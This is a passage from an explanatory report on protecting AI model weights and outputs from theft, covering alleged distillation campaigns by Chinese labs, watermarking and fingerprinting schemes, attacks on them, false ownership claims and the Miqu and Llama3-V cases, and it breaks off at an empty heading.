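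The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled has a different problem. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI itself published.

The agencies also say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that they present no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work because of the scale of the campaigns, but scale only shows how much data the companies collected, not how much that data improved their models. The advisory also repeats details from Anthropic's February post, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours, so it is only partly independent of the targeted companies' accounts.

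### Ordinary practice or theft

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September accusations (The Business Times, *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude*, 2026), and Z.ai did not immediately respond to those in October.

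A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce answered for them, calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

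Some independent researchers were also sceptical, at least at first. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled its new model, and that some credited its technical innovations. Anthropic's figure of 23 million exchanges, published seven weeks later, addresses part of the objection but doesn't show how much Claude contributed to Kimi K3.

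Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits of distillation are uneven, and that a developer with no training process of its own for some skill can gain a lot from a little data. It describes most distillation as fairly benign work in which a model cleans and refines data the developer already has.

The charge of a double standard has some force. American companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing without permission, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. When Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, none replied before publication. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites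 a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data. Moonshot offers that model's weights for download, though, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts.

How a developer gets a model's answers therefore matters as much as what it does with them. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud, whatever one thinks of distillation. A developer that pays for its own account but ignores a ban on training rival models has broken a contract, which many people would hesitate to call theft. Google says that extraction "effectively represents a form of intellectual property (IP) theft". Its claim concerns the value of what the distiller takes, so it would apply even to a customer who paid in full.

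### Conversations that others have saved

A developer can also obtain a model's answers without querying it. Some services that resell access to Claude save their users' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on conversations bought from such vendors, and that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company.

Monitoring is much less effective when resellers sell their users' conversations, because the questions come from thousands of real people with real tasks and lack the repetition that reveals a distillation campaign. Tom's Hardware considers this the hardest route to stop. The model's owner can still look for the resellers, whose accounts have to carry traffic for many users, but it cannot recall conversations they have already sold. An output watermark would at least stay in the text after it is sold.

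The users of these services are also victims, since they often do not know that anyone is saving their conversations. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The material included company data, working passwords and other sensitive information that the customers meant for a different company.

### The cost to honest customers

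Anthropic says its classifier has a false positive rate of less than 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Whether that is low enough depends on how common distillation is. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and its classifier blocks 90% of distillers' requests and 0.1% of legitimate requests. If distillers send 1% of all requests, the classifier blocks 900,000 of theirs and 99,000 legitimate ones, so about one blocked request in ten is legitimate. If they send only 0.1%, it blocks 90,000 of theirs and almost 100,000 legitimate ones, so more than half of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the classifier's error rates are the same.

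An owner can reduce the harm by waiting for several signs before it bans an account, but a customer can lose money on a single request. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for certain requests that it blocks, KultureGeek reports. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but customers whose requests are blocked by mistake also pay and get no answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

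Secretly altered answers are harder to justify than blocked ones, because a customer can see a refusal and complain. If the owner secretly moves a customer to a weaker model by mistake, the customer may conclude that the product is poor, or rely on a bad answer. The owner is also unlikely to learn of the mistake, because the customer has no reason to report it. SecureWorld adds that heavy users may wonder whether they are getting the model they pay for, now that the agencies have publicly recommended the practice.

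The agencies want owners to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's answers change, which requires owners to know which customers are researchers or evaluators. An evaluator who uses an ordinary account to test the same product everyone else gets will send thousands of similar questions aimed at one skill, a pattern that closely resembles distillation in monitoring data.

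## The case for combining: what each measure covers and how they support one another

If an owner protects a model against only one route of theft, thieves can still use another. Suppose each of three routes gives thieves a 20% chance of success each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 49%, and closing one route only lowers it to 36%.

Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) reached a similar view in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, after classifying 36 protection schemes. They distinguished proactive schemes, which try to prevent misuse, from reactive ones such as watermarks, which help after it has happened. They called proof of ownership a weak form of protection because the owner must first find the copy. Few of the methods they reviewed dealt with several threats at once.

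Lederer and colleagues suggested combining watermarks with locks built into the model and with deliberately fragile models. To make a model fragile, the owner splits some of its neurons so that its answers stay the same but become very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Fine-tuning, a common way to remove a watermark, then ruins the model. They warned, however, that measures that alter the same parts of a model may interfere with one another.

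### Which measures cover which routes

Lederer and colleagues considered customers who pass on a copy of a model and attackers who extract a model through its API, but not intruders who break in and take the model file. They also use "model access control" for protections built into the model, whereas security engineers mostly use the term for the logins, approvals and transfer limits around it. The table covers all three routes and uses the engineers' meaning.

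| Route | Access control and egress limits | Encryption and protected hardware | Guarding the outputs | Watermarks and fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Prevents some thefts and slows others | Prevents use of the copy, unless the thief also gets the key | Does nothing | Proves the theft, if the owner can examine the copy |
| Leak by a permitted recipient | Does nothing once the recipient has the file, though records narrow the list of suspects | Slows it, if the recipient can run the model only in protected hardware | Does nothing | Proves whose model it is, and can show whose copy leaked |
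| Extraction through the API | Slows it, by keeping some distillers from opening accounts | Does nothing | Slows and detects it | Sometimes proves it, if the student inherited a mark |

Only the first row covers prevention. Access control and encryption support each other there, because an intruder who gets past the logins still needs the key. If each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. The failures are not independent if one administrator controls both the storage and the key server, so the owner should put different people in charge of them.

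Watermarks and fingerprints are the only type of measure that helps against every route of theft. Against extraction, an output watermark can reveal distillers whom monitoring missed, and the owner can use monitoring to identify which accounts should get the strongest marks.

The owner has the fewest options against a leak, because a recipient who runs the model on ordinary machines already has a readable copy. Watermarks and access records depend on each other most in this case.

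### A separate mark in each copy

If every copy has the same watermark, the owner can show that it owns a leaked model but not who leaked it. The owner's records list everyone who received the model, but any of them could be the leaker. To find the leaker, the owner can put a different mark in each recipient's copy and record who received which. Lederer and colleagues use the word "fingerprint" only for marks of this kind.

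The records also make the mark stronger evidence. Suppose a leaked copy's mark is damaged, and the test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly matching it to any given innocent recipient. If the owner checks 1,000 innocent recipients, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. If the records show that only five recipients had that version before it leaked, the chance falls to 0.5%.

The watermark can make up for gaps in the logs. An intruder may copy a recipient's file without being logged, or delete the log entry afterwards, but the copy still has that recipient's watermark. A match therefore does not prove that the recipient leaked the file deliberately.

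A watermark also does not show which person within a company was responsible for a leak. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, thousands of people probably had access, according to a security executive quoted by Fortune (2026). Those people could only query the model, but a company that receives the weights may share them just as widely. If 4,000 people at 40 companies could reach the files, a separate watermark for each company would cut the list of suspects to about 100. To narrow it further, investigators would need that company's login records.

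### What the watermark did in the Miqu leak

Mistral had watermarked the model that leaked as miqu in 2024. VentureBeat reports that the files appeared around January 28 and that someone posted a link on 4chan the same day. People suspected Mistral without using the watermark, because the upload page gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models and some readers took the name to mean "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper machines.

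Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of the customer. He described the files as "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The Decoder reports that in early tests by users, it performed as well as or better than Mixtral, the company's best open model at the time.

Mensch did not say what kind of watermark was used, whether each customer had a different one, or whether it had helped Mistral find the source. He knew that the leaker worked for a customer, and he could have learned this from a separate watermark for each customer. But the employee might also have confessed, or Mistral might have given that version to only one customer, so the public evidence doesn't show that the watermark achieved anything.

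Mistral also did little to enforce its claim to the model. Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had sent partners a quantised copy. Users had already converted the files back to a 16-bit format several times, so the watermark would have had to survive those conversions too, and nobody in the discussion established whether it had.

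### When recipients compare copies

If each recipient's copy carries a different mark, two recipients can find the marks by comparing their copies, which would not work if every copy carried the same mark.

The simplest attack is for two recipients to average the weights of their copies. Because the copies are nearly identical, the average usually works as well as either. Suppose the owner marks each recipient's copy with a random 64-bit string and reads each bit from the sign of a sum of weights, as in Uchida's scheme. Where the two recipients' bits are the same, averaging preserves the sign. Where they differ, the two sums largely cancel, and the sign is effectively random. The averaged copy therefore matches each colluder's string on about 48 bits instead of 64.

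An innocent recipient's string would match on 48 or more bits only about once in 26,000 tests, so an owner who expects this attack could still have a good case, but would miss the attack by requiring a near-perfect match. When more recipients collude, less of each string survives.

Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, found that averaging colluders' copies was effective against earlier marks for image generators. The averaged models still made good pictures, but the marks in those pictures matched none of the colluders well. Their own scheme makes the averaged model useless. Suppose a model multiplies a signal by two weights in turn. The owner gives one recipient the weights 2 and 3, and another −2 and −3. Both copies multiply the signal by 6, but the averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the averaged model multiplies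 the signal by 0. The real scheme also rescales and reorders weights, differently for each recipient.

When two recipients of Stable Diffusion v2 averaged their copies, FID rose from 23 to 79. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so a higher score means worse images. The protection assumes that the colluders average the copies as they are. If they could work out which weights in one copy correspond to which in the other, they could undo the changes before averaging.

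Planted fingerprints, the secret prompts with set answers, are vulnerable to a different attack. The colluders run their copies side by side and compare the answers to every query. If only one copy has a particular fingerprint, that copy gives an odd answer to the secret prompt while the others respond normally. The colluders can then return the majority's answer or refuse to reply.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, counter collusion between recipients by putting each fingerprint in a random subset of the copies. Their simulation had 2,048 copies, and each copy received each fingerprint with a probability of 0.243. If there are also 2,048 fingerprints and three recipients collude, all three copies will share about 2,048 × 0.243³ = 29 of them. The copies give the same secret answer to those 29 prompts, so the colluders notice nothing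 and return it.

The owner then gives every recipient one point for each detected fingerprint that its copy contains. Each of the three colluders scores 29, while an innocent recipient scores about 7. With more than 2,048 fingerprints, or about 500 per copy, the owner almost always identified at least one of the three colluders.

Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, with little loss of quality. Earlier methods could not plant that many without making the model noticeably worse. Nasery and colleagues chose fingerprint answers that were sensible but slightly unusual, which required smaller changes to the weights. When they planted 8,192 fingerprints and then trained the model further on other data, over 60% survived.

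More colluders make the task much harder. The number of fingerprints that guarantees detection grows in proportion to

2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)

where K is the number of colluders, N is the number of copies and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Going from three colluders to four multiplies the requirement by about 25, while doubling the number of recipients barely changes it. Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to stay small, because running K copies for every query costs K times as much. That reasoning doesn't apply to colluders who average their copies into a single model, which costs no more to run than one copy.

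The guarantee also assumes that colluders return any answer that all their copies agree on. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, shows that a dishonest host can suppress such answers even with a single copy.

Collusion is a particular risk in federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together and each receives a new copy after every round. *BlackCATT* (2026) confirms that giving each participant a different mark is not enough to withstand collusion. A participant can also leak a copy from an earlier round, which performs slightly worse but has a weaker mark. If the scheme is designed to resist collusion, participants cannot reliably judge how likely they are to be caught, which may deter some of them.

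### Passport layers

Some researchers build access control and watermarking into the model together. One method uses a passport, a secret set of numbers without which the model performs badly. Fan and colleagues introduced passports in 2019 to settle disputes in which a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model and claims to own it. The real owner could support its claim by presenting the passport that makes the model work.

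The lock is in the normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network within a useful range. Such a layer turns a signal x into

γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the signals, γ sets the scale and β shifts the result. In an ordinary network, γ and β are numbers that the model learned in training. In a passport layer, the software calculates them by running the passport through the network's own weights. A wrong passport gives the wrong scale and shift, and the errors spread through the rest of the network.

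Early designs had to retrain the model to give each recipient a separate passport. *CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) solves this with a chameleon hash. A hash function reduces data to a short digest, and normally nobody can find two inputs with the same digest. With a chameleon hash, someone who holds a secret key can find them. This lets the owner train one signature into the model and issue many different passports that all map to it. Each recipient gets a slightly different copy, a passport that works only with that copy, and a certificate.

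Xu and colleagues made five such copies of an image classifier that scored 95.0% on CIFAR-10 without protection. Each copy scored about as well with its own passport, but below 21% with any of the other four. The owner can therefore trace a leaked copy by trying every issued passport on it to find the one that works. Making all five copies took about 10 minutes. When an attacker fine-tuned a copy on 30% of the original training data, more than 95% of the signature remained readable.

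Unlike a plain watermark, CHIP leaves a thief who takes only the file with a nearly useless model. If a recipient leaks both the file and the passport, the owner still has evidence, which a plain lock would not provide. The lock itself is weak against such a recipient. Because γ and β depend only on the weights and the passport, the recipient could calculate them once, save them as ordinary numbers, and share a copy that needs no passport.

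The owner's signature would still be in the remaining weights of that copy. But the owner might not be able to trace the leaker, because the recipients' copies differ mainly in the small components that produce γ and β, which the leaker would have thrown away. An owner worried about dishonest recipients would therefore want another mark, spread through the rest of the weights.

The protection also takes a lot of computing power. Training a protected network took 3.4 to 3.7 times as long as training an unprotected one, and producing answers took about 1.3 times as long. If the same training ratio applied to GPT-4, its reported training cost of $78 million would rise to at least $260 million.

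### Invisible tokens and encrypted labels

In *ActiveDaemon*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) put the key in the input instead of the model. They trained image classifiers to answer correctly only when a picture contains a faint pattern, which they call a token. A separate network generates the token from the picture and the user's identity code, so it is different for every picture. During training, about a fifth of the pictures had tokens and correct labels, and the rest had no tokens and wrong labels.

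On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.4% with the right token and 11.3% without one, against 93.4% for an unprotected model. A thief could not reuse an intercepted token on a different picture, because accuracy was then only 12.5%. The lock also prevented people without tokens from extracting the model through its answers. A student model trained on the locked model's answers scored 9.7%, compared with 89.2% when trained on an unprotected model's.

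A paying customer has valid tokens and can still extract the model. However, the owner can recover the identity code from each picture with almost no errors, and so identify whose tokens a distiller is using. A plain watermark would not block unauthorised users, and a shared password would not show which customer made a request.

The identity check works best on the owner's server, where the owner can compare each code with a list of paying customers. The classifier accepts tokens made from many codes, so someone who leaks it together with the token generator could use a made-up code. The copy alone does not reveal who leaked it, because everyone has the same classifier. Ren and colleagues left theft by former staff and legitimate users to future work.

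*EncryIP* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier on encrypted labels, so that it outputs scrambled answers that can be read only with a secret key. Each customer has a different key, and all the keys unscramble a normal answer correctly. The owner can also create fake encrypted answers that each key decodes differently, which reveals whose key someone is using.

A toy example with ordinary arithmetic shows how this can work. Each customer's key is a pair of numbers, a and b, chosen so that a + 3b = 20. Suppose three customers have the keys (17, 1), (14, 2) and (11, 3). Their software calculates a + 3b to read a normal answer, and every customer gets 20. It calculates a + 6b for a fake answer, and the three customers get 23, 26 and 29.

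This scheme lets the owner identify customers after training the model only once, and an outsider with the file but no key cannot read the answers. But two customers who compare keys can break the tracing. In the toy version, the average of (17, 1) and (11, 3) is (14, 2), which belongs to the third customer. The real scheme has the same structure, so two customers could combine their keys to create ones the owner never issued.

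The encryption may also be weaker than its security proof suggests. The proof relies on a mathematical problem that is hard to solve only when the numbers come from an enormous range. In the published method, the classifier needs a separate output for every number in the range, so the range has to be small.

### Locks in large language models

Xu and colleagues tested CHIP on image and graph classifiers, and Ren and colleagues tested ActiveDaemon only on images. EncryIP is also built for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. None of the three has a published test on a large language model.

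Other researchers have built access control into language models themselves. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles the numbers that pass between a fine-tuned model's layers, so a user without the secret key gets only a dummy reply. Simpler designs train the model to refuse, or to imitate a weaker model, unless the prompt contains a password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can bypass these simpler designs without learning the password, by fine-tuning the model to behave as though the prompt contained it. Its own design rearranges the weights according to a key, to give different users different levels of ability.

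Companies that license a language model usually want to fine-tune it for their own work. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that this legitimate fine-tuning also weakens the lock in earlier designs, including passport layers. Its method avoids this by updating only a small set of important weights that serve as the key, but the paper leaves large language models to future research. Lederer and colleagues add that, as of 2023, hardly anyone other than the inventors had tested locks of this kind.

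For now, the owner of a large language model therefore has better reason to use protections outside the model than protections built into it. The owner could give each customer a separately marked, encrypted copy, release the key only to approved protected hardware, and record each release. An employee like the one who leaked miqu would then have to break the hardware's protection to get a readable file to upload, and that file would still contain the customer's mark.

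## Does a watermark hold against a determined thief, and does proof bring redress?

Watermarking a model helps its owner after a theft only if four conditions hold. The mark must survive what the thief does to the model, the owner must be able to examine the suspect model, the result must convince a third party such as a judge, and that third party must be able to order a worthwhile remedy. If each condition held 70% of the time once the earlier ones were met, the owner would succeed in 24% of thefts. Researchers mostly test whether watermarks survive, so a scheme with a perfect score may still be of little practical use.

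### Ten schemes against a thief who runs the model

Researchers usually test a fingerprint by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the marked model, as an ordinary user might. Nasery and colleagues tested ten published schemes against a thief trying to avoid detection. Their thief has the marked weights and offers the model's answers through an API. The thief knows how the scheme works but not the owner's secret queries, and has no other model of equal quality. The thief controls everything between the weights and the customer, and so can alter an answer before the owner sees it.

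The tests used language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. The thief evaded all of the secret queries for eight of the ten schemes, and 94% and 65% of them for the other two. The thief's model usually kept at least 90% of its performance on tests of following instructions, mathematics, science and factual recall.

Nasery and colleagues traced the failures to four weaknesses, and several schemes had more than one.

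| Weakness | What it means | Schemes affected, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim verification | The owner looks for an exact word or phrase | 7 |
| Overconfidence | The model is unusually sure of the answer it memorised | 5 |
| Unnatural queries | The secret questions look unlike anything a customer would ask | 4 |
| Statistical signatures | Marked answers share habits that also show up in ordinary answers | At least 2 |

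Overconfidence is hard to fix. An owner could train the fingerprint into the model more lightly, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase it more easily.

These percentages are measured per query, but an owner needs to judge whether the model as a whole is theirs. One of the eight schemes, Chain & Hash, uses randomly chosen words as its secret answers. When the owner accepted the secret word anywhere in the reply, evasion fell from 100% to about 95%. With 128 fingerprints, about six would still work, and an unrelated model would be unlikely to produce six random words in reply to the matching queries.

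The 65% figure is even less of a defeat for the owner, because about 35 of 100 answers in that test still showed the mark at a level that an innocent model's answer would reach only 1% of the time. If the answers are independent, the chance of an innocent model producing 35 such answers is less than 1 in 10⁴². For most of the other schemes, however, the thief left no trace of the mark that the owner could combine across answers.

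### Marks spread over many answers

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scheme with the 65% figure. The owner trains the model to favour the green tokens of a text watermark, but only in one secret domain, which was French in the paper's main tests. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens, which costs about $0.20.

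Gloaguen and colleagues detected the mark every time on three models, in 25 ordinary deployment settings and against five attempts to remove it. The attempts included further training on French conversations and rewriting the answers with a program designed to remove this kind of watermark. This is compatible with the 65% evasion rate because Gloaguen and colleagues pooled 1,000 answers, while Nasery and colleagues judged each answer separately. The two teams also tested different attacks, so the pooled test has not yet been tried against the most damaging one.

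A thief who learned the secret domain could refuse all questions in it. If the domain were French, the thief would lose many customers by doing so. A narrower domain would be harder to guess, but blocking it would drive away fewer customers.

The mark also harmed the model more than its inventors had measured. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the experiment on a model with 8 billion weights and had it write stories in French. GPT-5's rating of the stories' quality fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. The model's accuracy on French benchmark questions fell only from 64% to 61%, so an owner who checked only benchmark accuracy would have missed most of the damage to French-speaking customers.

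Hwang and colleagues reduced the damage by favouring a green token only when the model already gives it almost as high a probability as its top choice. If "grey" and "overcast" are nearly tied, favouring either one does little harm, but the method doesn't favour "damp" if it is far behind. This makes the mark too faint to find in one short answer, but an owner who can ask 1,000 questions can look for it across all the answers.

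With this method, the story rating was 7.40, against 7.51 for the unmarked model. The owner's test scores a model by how many standard deviations its count of green tokens lies above chance, and flags it at 4. A model without the watermark would exceed that score about 3 times in 100,000. The marked model's lowest score was about 10, after further training on French conversations. However, Hwang and colleagues tested only ordinary changes to the model. A fainter mark might be harder for a thief to learn, or easier to erase, and these tests cannot show which.

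### A secret kept outside the model

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint for the case Nasery and colleagues examined, where the thief controls the model's answers. A registration authority generates a secret key and uses it to build an encoder, a small program that scrambles sentences. The owner trains the model to unscramble them. To test a suspect model, a judge scrambles a sentence from the authority's list, sends it to the model's API, and compares the reply with the original sentence. The encoder isn't in the model's weights, so the thief cannot find it by inspecting them.

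The judge accepts a close match, so the thief gains little by changing a few words. The model also adds extra symbols to its reply as an error-correcting code. With 16 of them, for example, the judge can recover the full message even if the thief has corrupted any eight symbols.

Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models with up to 13 billion weights against more than ten attacks and reported success in every test. A key with a single wrong character never triggered the fingerprint. The training lowered four models' scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, by 1 to 9 percentage points. The largest drop, from 64% to 55% for Mistral 7B, is more than most owners would accept.

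The guarantee depends on an honest judge, an honest authority, a public API and a limit on how much of each reply the thief changes. The scrambled sentences also look nothing like customers' questions, one of the four weaknesses Nasery and colleagues identified. The main tests of iSeal did not include a thief who refuses to answer strange-looking input.

A rival team got much worse results from iSeal. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, it worked 10%, 90% and 100% of the time on three marked but otherwise unmodified models, and never after the researchers merged the marked model with another. Competitors may not set up a method as well as its inventors do, and a 10% success rate on an unmodified model suggests something went wrong with the set-up. Still, a court would want to know why the two teams got such different results.

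The rival team's own method uses 192 ordinary questions, each with two reasonable answers. The answers encode a 64-bit signature in 24 groups of eight bits. Eight groups are enough to carry the signature, so the owner can recover it even if eight groups are wrong or 16 are missing. The method succeeded in every test, but the tests covered only fine-tuning, compression, merging and changed prompts. None involved a thief who had studied the method to defeat it.

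The owner's position is stronger if someone can inspect the suspect's weights, because the thief cannot then edit the answers. Tang and colleagues simulated a thief who retrained the model to escape their weight-based fingerprint. The thief knew exactly how the fingerprint worked but not which 200 texts the owner would use to check for it. On one model with 7 billion weights, doubling the emphasis on evasion made the fingerprint only slightly less recognisable and badly damaged the model's performance. This was a single team's test of its own method, but it suggests that weights are harder to disguise than answers.

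### Models that nobody outside can query

All the tests that query the model assume that the thief offers it to the public. A thief has to do that to sell a cheaper copy, but not to use the model privately.

An intelligence service could run a stolen model on a closed network to write malicious software or sort intercepted messages. The owner might not know about the theft, and would have no API to query and no file to inspect, so even a watermark that survives every known attack would not help. Against theft by a state, the owner therefore has to rely on preventing the copy or making it unusable.

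Companies can also use a stolen model only internally. A drug company could use a competitor's model to choose which molecules to test, and outsiders would see only the resulting drugs. An owner with other grounds for suspicion, such as a tip from an employee, might persuade a court to order an inspection, and the mark would become useful only then.

A thief who sells the model only to selected customers falls between these cases. The owner could pose as a customer or ask a real one for help. A test that needs 1,000 questions is easy to run on a public service but could attract attention on a small private one.

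### Dishonest accusers

A third party also has to consider that the accuser may be lying. A company could claim that a competitor's model is a copy of its own in order to delay a product launch or obtain a payment.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a false ownership claim can easily succeed with image classifiers. Slight changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong label, and the same altered picture often misleads other classifiers. A dishonest accuser can collect pictures that mislead many models in the same way and register them as its secret watermark. When a competitor later releases a model, it appears to contain the watermark, although the competitor copied nothing.

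Liu and colleagues tested five well-known watermarking and fingerprinting schemes, and false claims succeeded against all of them in realistic settings, as well as against the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. These results do not apply directly to language models, but they show that a match with a secret test set is weak evidence when the accuser could choose the set freely.

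The judge's threshold also matters. Suppose independent models give up to 20% of the secret answers, and damaged copies give at least 60%. A threshold just above 20% catches more copies but makes false claims easier, while a threshold of 60% lets a thief escape by damaging the mark a little more. Liu and colleagues recommend a middle value, which the judge should set before hearing any claim.

An honest accuser can also be wrong, because innocent models sometimes give the secret answers by chance. Natural-looking questions are harder for a thief to filter out, but they can increase this risk. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models may give the same answers to such questions because they share public knowledge.

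### What registration can and cannot prevent

An owner can register a mark by depositing a digest of its secret key and signature with a timestamping service before releasing the model. The digest reveals nothing about the mark, but changing the mark later would produce a different digest.

*From Bits to Beliefs* explains why registration is necessary. Its signature depends on a secret rule that sets which answer to each question counts as 0 and which as 1. A claimant who could choose the rule after seeing a model's answers could make those answers spell out any name. Registration also helps when a thief adds a second mark to a stolen model and claims to own it, because the real owner's mark has the earlier date.

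Registration does not stop the false claims that Liu and colleagues studied, because the accuser prepares the pictures before the competitor's model exists and has a genuine early timestamp. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same problem in three fingerprinting methods. It proposes requiring the fingerprint to match a specific target, rather than accepting similar responses from two models as proof.

Another remedy is to give the accuser less choice. In iSeal, the authority picks the key and the sentences, and the judge asks the questions. Chain & Hash uses a cryptographic calculation to select the secret answers, so the owner cannot pick convenient ones. Yet Chain & Hash was also one of the schemes whose fingerprints a thief could almost completely suppress, so a scheme that is strong against dishonest accusers can still be weak against thieves.

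Competing companies, some of them in rival countries, would have to trust a central authority with keys that could expose their fingerprints or support false accusations.

Proof can also lose its value once the owner has used it. Xiong and colleagues note that the owner may have to reveal at least one secret question and its answer in a lawsuit. The defendant could then train the model to forget that pair and share it with other thieves. An owner with thousands of independent fingerprints can reveal a few and still use the rest as proof. In iSeal, the judge uses a new sentence for each case, and training a model to forget one sentence did not remove its response to the others.

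Gloaguen and colleagues expect that even a claimant with a good match would need supporting records, such as training data, computing logs or electricity bills. The accused can use similar records to show that it trained its own model, which is probably the best protection for an innocent company.

### What a court could order

In the United States, an owner could sue under trade secret, copyright or contract law. A watermark would help in different ways with each.

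Trade secret law is the best fit for stolen weights. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an owner sue over valuable information that it took reasonable measures to keep secret. A court can order the defendant to stop using the information and to pay damages. Access controls help the owner in court even if they failed to stop the thief, because they show that the owner tried to protect the model. A watermark can show that the defendant has the owner's model, but the owner must also show that someone obtained it improperly.

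That second step is difficult in extraction cases. The Act allows reverse engineering, which is how a distiller might describe training on a model's answers. The owner could reply that the distiller used false accounts to get those answers, and the Act treats misrepresentation as an improper means. After a public leak, the owner can still sue the person who leaked the weights, but it is hard to argue that weights anyone can download remain secret.

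Copyright would be more useful after a public leak, since it can apply to anyone who copies a protected work. But American copyright law requires a human author. People write the training software and choose the data, but the software calculates the weights. An owner would have to persuade a court that those human choices amount to authorship of the weights. Even then, the owner would need a different argument against distillation, because a student model contains none of the teacher's weights.

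A contract is easier to enforce against a partner who leaks a model, particularly if each partner's copy has its own mark. For open-weight models, the contract is usually a licence that sets conditions, such as a ban on commercial use. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no precedent had established whether such licences are enforceable.

It is hard to predict how much weight a court would give a watermark. Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal with lawsuits in mind, and the lawsuit they cite is Tesla's against a former employee and a start-up over AI trade secrets. They cite no case that a model watermark or fingerprint decided. Xu and colleagues cite two disputes in their survey. Mistral publicly asked only for attribution after the miqu leak, and the Llama3-V dispute ended within days.

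A judgment also has to be enforceable. An owner can collect damages from a company with customers and bank accounts in the same country, but has little hope of collecting from an anonymous uploader or a foreign intelligence service.

### How public comparison ended Llama3-V

On May 29, 2024, three students released Llama3-V, an AI model that could interpret images. Four days later, a GitHub user pointed out that it had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). The Chinese company ModelBest had released that model earlier in May.

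TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Llama3-V's code was very similar to that of ModelBest's model, with some variables renamed. Llama3-V also used special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined for its model. A post on Hugging Face accused the Llama3-V team of deleting a question about the similarities and hiding the model's page.

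The strongest evidence came from both models' ability to read characters on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, an ability that nobody had planted as a fingerprint. The slips are Chinese texts from the Warring States period, more than 2,000 years ago, and researchers had spent months scanning and labelling the characters by hand. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that the researchers had never published this data, and that the two models made the same mistakes. Two teams might separately train models to read ancient characters, but those models would be very unlikely to make the same errors on data that only one team had.

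Two of the students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised on June 3, five days after the release. They admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). The team withdrew the model.

All four conditions held in this case, even though there was no planted watermark and no court was involved. The students had made few changes to what they copied and had published the result, so anyone could compare the models. The evidence was easy to understand, and the students had reputations to protect. ModelBest had released its own model to the public, so it wanted credit and a withdrawal, which the students could provide at once. A company that secretly copied a closed model and earned money from it would have much more reason to deny everything, and public pressure might not make it back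 down.

### A blind trial and a contested case

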